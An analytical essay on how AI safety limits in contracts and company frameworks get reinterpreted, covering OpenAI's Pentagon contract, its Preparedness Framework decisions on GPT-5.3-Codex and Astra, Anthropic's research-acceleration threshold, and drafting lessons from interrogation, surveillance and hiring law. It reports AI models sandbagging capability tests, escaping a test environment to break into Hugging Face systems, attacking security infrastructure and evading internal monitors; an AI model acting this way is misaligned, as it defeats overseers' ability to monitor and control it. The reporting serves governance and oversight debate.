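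It also argues that a cloud-only model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need the model on board. This is true of a drone that must keep fighting after the enemy jams its radio link. But Astral Codex Ten points out that a model in the cloud could steer a drone the same way a pilot in Nevada can fly one on another continent.

The safety systems could protect much more if OpenAI may use them to block lawful uses, because it could then enforce its red lines even where the law is weak. Otherwise, they only help enforce existing limits, and the Pentagon's interpretation of the law still determines what they should block. OpenAI has not published a clause that gives it the right to block lawful uses, and such a right would be hard to reconcile with "all lawful purposes" or with Hegseth's order against usage constraints.

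The contract papers released to The Intercept don't settle this question. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the version dated February 27. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes another version that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says it was a draft and the Pentagon removed the phrase when the company objected. If so, OpenAI defended its safeguards, but the draft also shows that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals.

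Two later developments could weaken OpenAI's position. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, calls for contracts that prevent suppliers from "disabling or degrading" critical systems without federal approval. The Pentagon might argue that a safety update degrades a model if it makes the model refuse more requests. The D.C. Circuit then accepted that a supplier could be excluded over the fear that it might alter its model to block authorised functions. OpenAI can distinguish its case if its contract actually gives it control over the safety systems. Without such a clause, using its most effective protection could expose it to the same treatment as Anthropic.

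OpenAI's cleared staff might notice a forbidden use and report it. The contract papers describe embedded engineers who help government employees use the system and may work in "warfighting support settings", so they should see more than a supplier normally would. But their main job is to make the system useful to the people they would have to report, and the expert Astral Codex Ten consulted doubted that the Pentagon would meaningfully involve them in sensitive work.

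OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if it discovered a breach. It would first have to decide that the Pentagon's use was unlawful or contrary to policy, probably against the advice of the Pentagon's lawyers. The military could then turn to a supplier with weaker safeguards.

### Why a limit defined by another text is weak

Critics mainly object that OpenAI's limits restrict the government no more than its own reading of the law does. Laperruque points out that the authorities the contract lists have rarely prevented large surveillance programmes, such as the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. A contract requiring compliance with the same law would have permitted that collection for as long as the government's interpretation prevailed.

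This complaint is slightly overstated, because the exclusion of intelligence agencies, the mention of purchased data and the cloud-only deployment all restrict the Pentagon in ways that general law does not. But it is largely right about the weapons clause, which forbids only what some other rule already forbids.

The underlying weakness is incorporation by reference. When a limit points to another text, it restrains the bound party only as much as the most permissive reading of that text the party can act on. OpenAI's weapons clause refers to Pentagon policy. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which depends on the word "appropriate". A permissive reading of that word loosens both the directive and the contract, even if everyone agrees on what the contract itself means.

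A contract limit that relies on another legal text is subject to that text's exceptions and any secret interpretations of it. For example, OpenAI's contract requires compliance with Executive Order 12333, but in 2001 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that a President can waive that order without telling the public. If the government still held that view, OpenAI might think the order protected Americans when the President had already waived it.

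The weapons ban applies if law, regulation or policy requires human control, so one strict rule is enough to trigger it. But listing all three adds little protection if the same department's lawyers interpret each of them permissively.

Referring to the law still helps the parties avoid contradictory duties and spares them from writing their own surveillance code. It can also make a contract stricter over time, if "law" means the law as it stands when the contract is applied. Under that reading, if Congress required human control of certain weapons next year, OpenAI's ban would immediately cover them. OpenAI claims that the contract instead fixes the law as of signing, which would protect the ban against looser rules but could also make it harder to rely on stricter ones.

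The government also limits its own use of AI by reference to what is lawful. NSPM-11 forbids the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against Americans, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. A government lawyer who concludes that a surveillance programme is authorised and lawful has also concluded that this ban does not apply to it.

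## AI companies interpreting their own safety frameworks

In February 2026 OpenAI relied on its interpretation of an unclear passage in its safety framework to release a model, and it published that interpretation the same day. Outsiders can therefore compare the original wording, the company's interpretation and the evidence it had.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI first treated a model as High in this area when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software and carries out long computing tasks.

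### Two readings of the cybersecurity row

In the framework's table of requirements, the safeguards column for High cyber capability requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and mentions no further condition. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. If the company's own staff used one widely, it could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers.

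According to the risk column of the same row, a model that can get around OpenAI's technical controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, stop the company from tracking all its other risks. Long-range autonomy is OpenAI's term for a model's ability to carry out a long harmful sequence of actions without human direction.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, says the company had "recently realized" that wording in its safety framework was ambiguous. Readers might think that any model with High cyber capability needed misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, so on this reading the requirement did not apply.

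The narrow reading has a sensible basis, because safeguards exist to reduce risks and the risk column describes a danger that requires both capabilities. A second table, for capabilities that OpenAI was still learning to measure, also links long-range autonomy to misalignment. If a model has this autonomy and is High in any area, the table's "potential response" is to require a report on misalignment safeguards.

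But the strict reading fits the text somewhat better. The drafters put other conditions, such as "large-scale internal deployment", in the safeguards column and could have added autonomy there. The cyber row would also add little on the narrow reading, because the second table already covers models that combine autonomy with High capability.

The best argument for the strict reading is in an appendix, which lists five claims a company can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. The first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI can claim if evaluations show that the model cannot act autonomously in the way the threat requires. If a lack of autonomy meant that no safeguards were needed, there would be no reason to list it as a way of satisfying the safeguards requirement.

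The two readings therefore differ mainly in the burden of proof. Both allow OpenAI to use a model that lacks long-range autonomy. The strict reading requires OpenAI to show through evaluations that the model lacks this autonomy, or to rely on another safeguard, such as effective monitoring. The narrow reading requires nothing of OpenAI until it concludes that the model has long-range autonomy.

### The Midas Project's accusation

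The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its safety framework and therefore SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group also argued OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous.

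OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, which measure something related to that capability, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The group is made up of company leaders who oversee the framework. California's Attorney General would not say whether an investigation was under way.

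The Safety Advisory Group has limited independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members, usually for one year, and makes the final decisions, with or without the group's advice. The board can reverse those decisions, and one of its committees can review them. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group decides, but the framework does not say who decides what an unclear safeguard means.

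### Evidence about OpenAI's motives

The timing is suspicious because the narrow reading appeared in public just when OpenAI needed it. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to make the question urgent, but OpenAI had had almost ten months to notice the problem. Stein-Perlman (2025), an outside reader, noticed it the month the framework came out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* stated that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, with a footnote adding that those safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy.

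Zach Stein-Perlman's footnote also supports OpenAI's case. He called the company "very untrustworthy on AI safety" in the same post, so he had no reason to invent an ambiguity that would suit it. The words "in conjunction with" had been in the framework from the start, which makes the narrow reading more credible than one the company's lawyers had built from unrelated texts.

OpenAI had a practical reason to prefer that reading. It had been monitoring its internal use of coding models for five months, but asynchronously, so actions could take effect before they were checked. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for the safeguards report that the framework requires. On the strict reading, it would have had to find other evidence that internal use was safe or limit that use.

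However, OpenAI itself published its interpretation, described the reading it was rejecting and admitted that it lacked good tests for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project could make its case largely because of these disclosures. OpenAI also had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached High in cybersecurity, so a company determined to avoid its framework could have declared the model below that level.

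### Different standards of proof for different capabilities

Even if OpenAI interpreted the framework correctly, it had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and this was the weaker part of its case. In the same system card, it handled uncertainty about three capabilities in different ways.

| Capability | OpenAI's evidence | OpenAI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber capability | The model passed all three benchmarks, which was necessary but not sufficient for High | Could not rule it out, so treated it as present |
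| High AI self-improvement capability | The model did about as well as its predecessor on one test and slightly worse on another | Ruled it out |
| Long-range autonomy | Proxy tests, with no robust evaluations or threshold | Had no evidence of it, so treated it as absent |

OpenAI responded to doubt about cybersecurity capability by adding safeguards against human attackers, but it treated misalignment safeguards as optional when it was in doubt about long-range autonomy. Had it applied its cyber standard to autonomy, it would have had to ask whether it could rule the capability out. Its proxy tests were a poor basis for ruling it out, because OpenAI did not consider them robust.

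The definitions of the two capabilities also overlap. OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model was able to automate cyber operations from end to end. Its framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a sequence of actions sufficient for a High-level threat, "e.g., a cyberattack", without human direction. A model that can automate an entire attack seems close to meeting that definition.

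OpenAI could answer that attacking a test network is much easier than evading a company's defences for weeks, and some of its evidence supports this. Irregular, a security company, gave the model challenges that required planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, and it solved none of them. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its capabilities, which is a further reason not to treat poor test results as proof that a capability is missing.

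To apply Johnsen's reversal test, suppose OpenAI had wanted a reason to keep GPT-5.3-Codex away from its staff. It could have cited the missing evaluations and the tens of hours of progress, and concluded that it could not rule out long-range autonomy. It is hard to believe that the company would then have found the proxy tests reassuring enough to let staff use the model. This suggests that its wishes influenced how it judged the evidence, although it does not show that anyone acted in bad faith.

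### Whether the July incident met the Critical threshold

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI, one was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and the other was a stronger, unreleased model. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* that the models had operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said that models like these clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

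The clause covers "large-scale internal deployment", so OpenAI could also have argued that a test is not a deployment. Nolan does not report that it did. One safeguard can depend on several uncertain terms, so resolving the dispute about autonomy would not necessarily bring this one into force.

The experts Nolan interviewed were more concerned with the Critical threshold. A model meets it in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also does if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

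Johnston thought a plain reading covered the incident, but he conceded that "all severity levels" might require more serious flaws than the models had exploited. "Many" could also exclude a model that had broken into only one other company's systems. The second route to Critical uses neither term, but applying it requires deciding what counts as novel and how well defended a target must be. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not qualify as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

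OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the threshold, saying only that it was reviewing the incident and would publish a technical report. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had assessed Sol as High. It later called a different model, Astra, the first it had designated Critical, which implies that neither model in the incident had received that designation. In its main public statements on Astra that August and on September 1, OpenAI did not explain which part of the definition the two models failed to meet.

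### Astra and a stricter use of the same threshold

OpenAI applied the threshold more cautiously to Astra, which it said had not been involved in the incident. On August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it began adding safeguards before reaching a final conclusion. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

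OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests that provided the main evidence, in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and developed working attacks on both. Experts supervised the model but were not allowed to give it ideas. The browser test took 41 hours in total because experts found that the first version Astra attacked lacked some of the usual protections and asked it to try again on the official release.

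OpenAI also had evidence it could have used to argue for a lower rating. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in one of its tests. OpenAI could also have said that a browser and an operating system were not "many" systems. Instead, it accepted a designation that delayed an important product and required expensive safeguards. The July incident had made a lower rating harder to defend in public, but OpenAI deserves credit for interpreting the definition against its commercial interest.

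### What "halt further development" stopped

Once a model reaches Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The text does not specify whether the halt covers all work on the model or only dangerous work. OpenAI stopped some activities and continued others.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What it continued or resumed |
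|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the July incident | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | A limited and more secure way of executing code |
| August 7 | Work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Work on Astra that did meet them |
| By August 18 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned training run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
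| August 28 | Some smaller experimental runs | The large training run |

OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and released Astra 27 days later, on September 3. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the Hugging Face incident and the early findings about Astra as reasons for slowing down, so the two-week pause was not simply a consequence of the framework. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

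A strict reader would expect all development of Astra to stop until OpenAI had written the new standards. OpenAI instead stopped each activity until it met stronger security requirements. Another part of the framework supports this approach, because it requires extra safeguards "during development" for Critical models, which makes sense only if some development continues. Stopping everything could also have delayed the research needed to make Astra safe. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first.

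The clause would have allowed OpenAI to do much less. It requires the company to have "specified" standards, but it does not require outside approval or explicitly require the safeguards to be working already. A company could therefore write a standard and end its halt the same day. OpenAI instead kept activities paused until they met the new requirements, but the clause would still allow it to do less for the next model.

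It is also unclear when the duty to halt began. In early August OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical, and it announced its firm conclusion on September 1, four days after it restarted the large training run. If the duty arises only with a firm conclusion, there may have been little left to halt, because most of the new safeguards were already in place by then. Another section of the framework applies to models "forecasted to reach" Critical capability, but it requires additional safeguards, not a halt.

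#### The costs OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from rebuilding its training environments. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity.

Fortune called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development because of safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. If so, the framework affected the company's behaviour, even though OpenAI interpreted "halt" generously.

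#### Whether the safeguards were sufficient

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI also had to decide whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Stein-Perlman had complained in 2025 that this phrase does not specify how certain the company must be. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra met the standard.

OpenAI's evidence on Astra was mixed. In one test based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers instructed it to commit certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI could reasonably reply that these tests were deliberately adversarial and that monitoring was only one layer of protection. A more cautious reviewer could have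 accepted the same results and still wanted better monitoring first, because the framework gives no figure that would settle the disagreement.

### Later texts and the February question

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May 2026, does not settle whether High cyber capability alone requires misalignment safeguards. It repeats the definition of High cyber capability almost word for word as its second tier of cyber risk, but does not link that tier to a specific safeguard for internal use. It covers autonomy and deception under a separate category, loss of control, and calls most of that category's tiers "exploratory".

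According to the document, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. Applying this approach to long-range autonomy in February would probably have triggered the safeguards on either reading. But OpenAI presents it as an example of past caution and does not promise to apply it to every capability.

The May document may also have made the older promise harder to enforce, because OpenAI designates it as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI could argue that the misalignment safeguard in the cyber row has been a voluntary commitment since at least May. That argument is weaker for the February release, which came three months before the new document.

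OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards for Astra, even for internal use, because of the model's "cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". This is consistent with the narrow reading, that the framework requires such safeguards only when a model has both capabilities. But Astra had both, so the statement does not show what OpenAI would require for a model with only one.

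In the February system card, OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in a future version of the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company was rewriting the document in August, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, presents alignment tests and close monitoring as the company's approach to internal deployment. OpenAI can adopt these measures as good practice without settling whether its framework required them in February.

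The question matters less for OpenAI's strongest models now that they are both skilled at cyberattacks and highly autonomous. It could still matter for a specialised model that finds software flaws very well but is poor at long tasks. It would also matter if California examined the February release.

### Anthropic's "observed or expected" threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold applies if the speed-up is observed or expected, so the company cannot avoid it merely by pointing out that current models have not produced one. This wording means the limit can take effect before the danger arrives, but it also makes the limit depend on the company's own forecast.

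METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

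On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended S-1, a document for investors, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It therefore relied on the word "expected" in the phrase "observed or expected".

The policy's wording allows this choice, and it can be responsible, since a company that waits for proof may act too late. But it leaves open whether the observed speed-up was already large enough. METR's estimate may not settle this, because it concerns well-specified tasks, and much of research is deciding which tasks are worth doing. Anthropic could accept that its models were improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks and still deny that it had observed enough acceleration in research as a whole.

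METR's criticism of the August report matters for timing because a company that underestimates its current speed is likely to underestimate its future speed too. It may then reach an "expected" threshold months late without changing the meaning of any word. Outsiders would find this difficult to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions force readers to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

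The available evidence does not show that Anthropic reinterpreted its threshold. METR disputed the company's account of the facts, and Anthropic later declared that the threshold applied. In the February case, by contrast, OpenAI announced a narrower reading of its framework and then concluded from weak evidence that this reading did not cover the model.

OpenAI's threshold for AI research depends more on current effects. A model reaches High if its impact, compared with 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. In September OpenAI judged that Astra was below this level, although the model had solved 78% of a set of real research bugs that had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. If the threshold had included an "expected" clause, OpenAI might have decided differently, because it would also have had to consider what its next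 models were likely to do.

### Open revisions of a framework

Companies also change their frameworks openly, and critics sometimes describe these changes as if they were reinterpretations. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it published a list of changes. The company stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability and split its old "model autonomy" category into separate parts, including long-range autonomy.

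A company can also openly replace a promise it has not kept. According to Stein-Perlman, the earlier framework promised that qualified independent parties would audit OpenAI's evaluations, and OpenAI ignored this commitment. The 2025 version provides for outside testing only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it. He called the new wording "weaker but more honest". If he is right, OpenAI first broke the rule and then amended it, without needing to reinterpret it.

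Anthropic has also revised its safety policy. Axios noted that the company had "previously committed" to pausing the training of powerful models in some circumstances. A company that narrows the meaning of "pause" instead of revising the commitment can still take credit for it.

OpenAI's February note falls between a revision and a private reinterpretation. It was public and dated, like a revision, but it left the framework's wording unchanged and presented the narrower meaning as what the company had always intended. OpenAI could have added "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to the safeguards column before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. That would have made it clear that the rule had changed, and OpenAI would have had to defend the change on its merits.

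## Drafting limits that are hard to reinterpret

In the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, Congress tried to repair the law on interrogation in two ways. It limited interrogators of prisoners in military custody to the techniques in the Army's field manual on interrogation, and it banned "cruel, inhuman, or degrading treatment or punishment" of anyone in American custody, including the CIA's prisoners. Within two years, government lawyers had interpreted the ban as allowing much of what the CIA wanted to do. In 2015 Congress limited the CIA to the field manual's techniques as well.

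### Listing what is permitted

The U.S. Code's *Detainee Treatment* chapter bans whatever cruel treatment the Fifth, Eighth and Fourteenth Amendments to the Constitution prohibit. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the War Crimes Act, the Detainee Treatment Act* (2007), Steven Bradbury noted that the Fourteenth does not bind the federal government and that the Eighth protects only people convicted of crimes. That left the Fifth, under which courts ask whether an official's conduct "shocks the conscience". Bradbury argued that the answer depends partly on the importance of the government's purpose, and he thought no purpose was more important than preventing terrorist attacks. He concluded that the CIA could use six techniques, including keeping a prisoner awake for up to 96 hours.

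Seven months before Congress passed the ban, OLC secretly concluded that the same six techniques met the treaty standard on which Congress based its definition. When drafters reuse an established phrase, they may also adopt interpretations of it that they have never seen.

A list of permitted techniques avoids the question of how much harm is too much. An interrogator who wants to keep a prisoner awake for four days has to find that technique in the Army's interrogation manual. The 2006 edition lists 19 techniques, and according to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon considered classifying some of them before it published them all. President Obama ordered every agency to follow the manual in 2009, and Congress made this a legal requirement in *Public Law 114–92* (2015). Army Times' *Army interrogation manual still leaves opening for torture, advocates warn* (2021) reports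 that campaigners who wanted a stricter manual knew of no current abuses that their changes would stop. This is only weak evidence that the list works, since Obama had ended the CIA's programme six years before Congress acted.

The 2015 statute also has weak points. It requires revisions of the manual to ensure that its practices do not involve "the use or threat of force". Chesney (2016), in *Annals of the Trump Administration #5*, asked whether this would stop a president from adding waterboarding to the manual. He thought "force" could be read to include waterboarding but did not have to be. He was more confident that another clause, which requires the Pentagon to publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect, ruled out a secret annex.

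Congress widened the exemption for law enforcement while drafting the statute. A June version in the Congressional Record (2015) would have let the FBI and similar agencies keep using only "non-coercive techniques". The final statute exempts their officers from the list altogether, although the 2005 ban still applies to them.

The same method would suit the hypothetical refund agent. The company could let it issue refunds of up to $50, no more than three a month to each customer, and do nothing else to an account. This would replace a rule requiring approval for "consequential" actions and leave a lawyer little to interpret. But the company would have to amend the list of permitted actions for every new function, and a careless drafter could still put something dangerous on it.

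### Replacing an elastic word with a defined term

The government had interpreted "relevant" in surveillance law to include every American's phone records. In 2015, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which added a requirement that the government use a "specific selection term" to limit each collection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* (2016). The Act defines the term so that a phone number qualifies but the name of a phone company does not.

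The new term ended the practice that prompted it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later found that the NSA no longer obtained call records in bulk. Congress still openly allowed the agency to collect the records of a suspect's contacts and of those contacts' contacts. If every phone has 100 contacts, one suspect's number can bring in records involving about 10,000 other phones.

Disputes then moved to borderline cases under the definition. The Hill's *Government used Patriot Act to gather website visitor logs in 2019* describes an order for logs showing which computers in one foreign country visited a single American web page, which any number of people could have visited. Senator Wyden asked the government whether several people sharing an internet address would count as one target. A precise search term does not by itself limit how many people a search affects, so a drafter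 who cares about that number should cap it directly.

### Testing effects and fixing meanings

Bradbury's 2007 opinion also shows how a limit that depends on intent can fail. The War Crimes Act covers certain mental harm from procedures "calculated to disrupt profoundly the senses". Bradbury acknowledged that prisoners might hallucinate after days without sleep. But he reasoned that sleep deprivation was not "calculated" to cause hallucinations, because CIA medical staff would stop it if they diagnosed any. He thus treated a safeguard as evidence of innocent intent. A test based on effect would have depended on whether prisoners hallucinated.

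Drafters can write limits that cover an action's effect as well as its intent. Obama's 2009 order told a task force to ensure that the government did not transfer prisoners to other countries "for the purpose, or with the effect" of evading its duty to treat them humanely. A surveillance clause in an AI contract could similarly limit how many Americans' records a search returns, whatever its purpose.

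The order also identified the field manual by its date of issue, September 6, 2006, so a later edition would not automatically change the rule. The 2015 statute is looser because it refers to the edition then in force "or any similar successor", and lawyers can argue about what counts as similar.

A limit can be reinterpreted even if its wording stays the same, so the 2009 order barred interrogators from relying on anything the Justice Department had written about interrogation law between September 11, 2001 and January 20, 2009, unless the Attorney General gave further guidance. Congress did not include this bar in the 2015 statute, so a president could remove it by revoking the order, without Congress.

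A company can settle how a rule is interpreted by adding worked examples to a dated version of its text. If the rule against running an agent unsupervised for more than 24 hours had included the sentence "A restart that keeps the agent's memory continues the same run", the lawyer who approved the restart script would have had no argument for doing so. However, drafters can only write examples for the workarounds they foresee.

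### Using one standard of proof

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses several standards of proof. It covers deployments with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address. Work on safeguards starts when a model "appears likely" to cross the threshold, but OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether it has crossed. OpenAI may relax its own safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.

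Demanding strong evidence before relaxing a safeguard makes sense, but a standard of "holistic judgment" leaves open what a reviewer should do when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. The safeguards apply if they are required unless the company can rule the capability out, but not if they are required only when the capability is more likely than not. If the policy doesn't specify which standard to use, the people who want to launch can choose one for each capability separately, as OpenAI did in February 2026 when it treated doubts about cyber capability and autonomy differently.

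A framework could instead treat every capability as present until specified tests rule it out. This would cause false alarms. If a company tests for ten capabilities, and each test has an independent 10% chance of failing to clear a harmless model, about 65% of harmless models will trigger at least one safeguard.

### Limiting exceptions and settling doubts

An exception is easier to police if a named person must sign it and it expires on a fixed date. But these features did little to restrain the CIA's programme in 2007. The CIA's director had to approve each plan for harsh interrogation personally, and each approval lasted at most 30 days, but he led the agency that wanted the information, and OLC had already told him the techniques were lawful. Stellar Wind also needed regular renewal, yet it ran for years.

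*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for federal agencies' use of AI. A 2024 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget and its 2025 replacement both make each agency's chief AI officer responsible for waivers, so the officer works for the organisation that wants the waiver. A limit that allows exceptions restricts more if the person who signs them gains nothing from the activity and the text limits the number of renewals.

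Even a careful text will leave some ambiguities, and a drafter can decide in advance who benefits from them. Courts commonly read unclear insurance policies against the insurer that wrote them. An insurer that dislikes the result has to rewrite the policy, and customers can see the new wording. An AI limit could similarly say that when its wording is unclear, the stricter reading applies until the organisation openly amends the text.

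The 2005 ban on cruel treatment had only half of this protection. Congress provided that a later law could supersede the ban only by doing so specifically. This prevented an implicit repeal, but Bradbury did not need a repeal, because he could interpret the ban narrowly.

The two AI memos come closer to being hard to reinterpret. They list uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as certain law enforcement risk assessments, and add that "no system should be considered too simple" to be covered. When the Trump administration replaced the first memo, it removed election systems and many educational uses from the list. Critics could see the changes by comparing the two lists. If the first memo had said only "high-impact", an agency lawyer could have excluded the same systems in an internal email.

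### When the regulated party decides whether the rule applies

Careful wording achieves little if an organisation can decide, without telling anyone, that the rule does not cover it. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission yearly bias audits of certain hiring software and publish the results. The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules define this as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

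Suppose an employer bases its decisions on a software score weighted at 34% and two interviews weighted at 33% each. The law applies, but it would stop applying if the employer moved one percentage point from the score to an interview, and applicants cannot see the weights.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about four months after the law took effect, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers confirmed audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit but added that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool.

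The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and the students could have missed an audit. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Public audits remained rare after the first months. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every public audit up to November 2024 and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

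The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Only nine of the 386 ratios they reported fell below 0.8, a common warning level for discrimination, which means one group was selected at 80% of the rate of the group selected most often. Yet auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. At $1,500 a day, withholding an audit for a year would cost at most $547,500 for a single violation, which may be less than the cost of a discrimination lawsuit.

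The city's enforcement agency did not make up for the weak trigger. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while state auditors who examined the same material found at least 17 possible problems.

#### "Solely" automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company could try to avoid this restriction by having an employee click "approve" after the software has in effect decided.

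The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because it only calculated credit scores, and banks decided whether to lend. The German court that referred the case found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges wanted to avoid a gap in which the agency counted as making no decision and the bank could not explain the score.

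The ruling's test is what actually determines the outcome, so a token human step is less useful to companies. But the ruling came five and a half years after the regulation took effect, and companies can now argue about what "strongly" means.

#### Self-exemption under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, that normally make a system high-risk. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt its own system if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies, which rules out many of the exemptions providers would be most tempted to claim.

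The provider must document its reasoning before selling the system, and the original Act also required it to register the system in an EU database. The European Commission proposed dropping registration for exempt systems in the proposal that led to the Act's 2026 amendment. Without a register, outsiders would face the same problem as the students in New York. The amendment postponed the duties for these uses to December 2027, so there is no record yet of how providers use the exemption.

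Under a safer trigger, every system in a listed category would be covered by default, and the provider would have to publish any claim to an exemption. In New York, each employer that uses software to score applicants would have to publish either an audit or its reason for not needing one. This would create paperwork for many harmless systems, but outsiders could see who had claimed an exemption.

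### A redraft of OpenAI's cyber safeguard

OpenAI read the disputed row of its framework as requiring misalignment safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. A stricter version, with illustrative numbers, might read:

1. This safeguard applies to every model unless the tests in Annex A, as published before its training began, rule out High cyber capability. The model's autonomy makes no difference.
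2. Until the safeguard is working, OpenAI may run the model internally for at most 1,000 hours a week, counting all copies and versions together.
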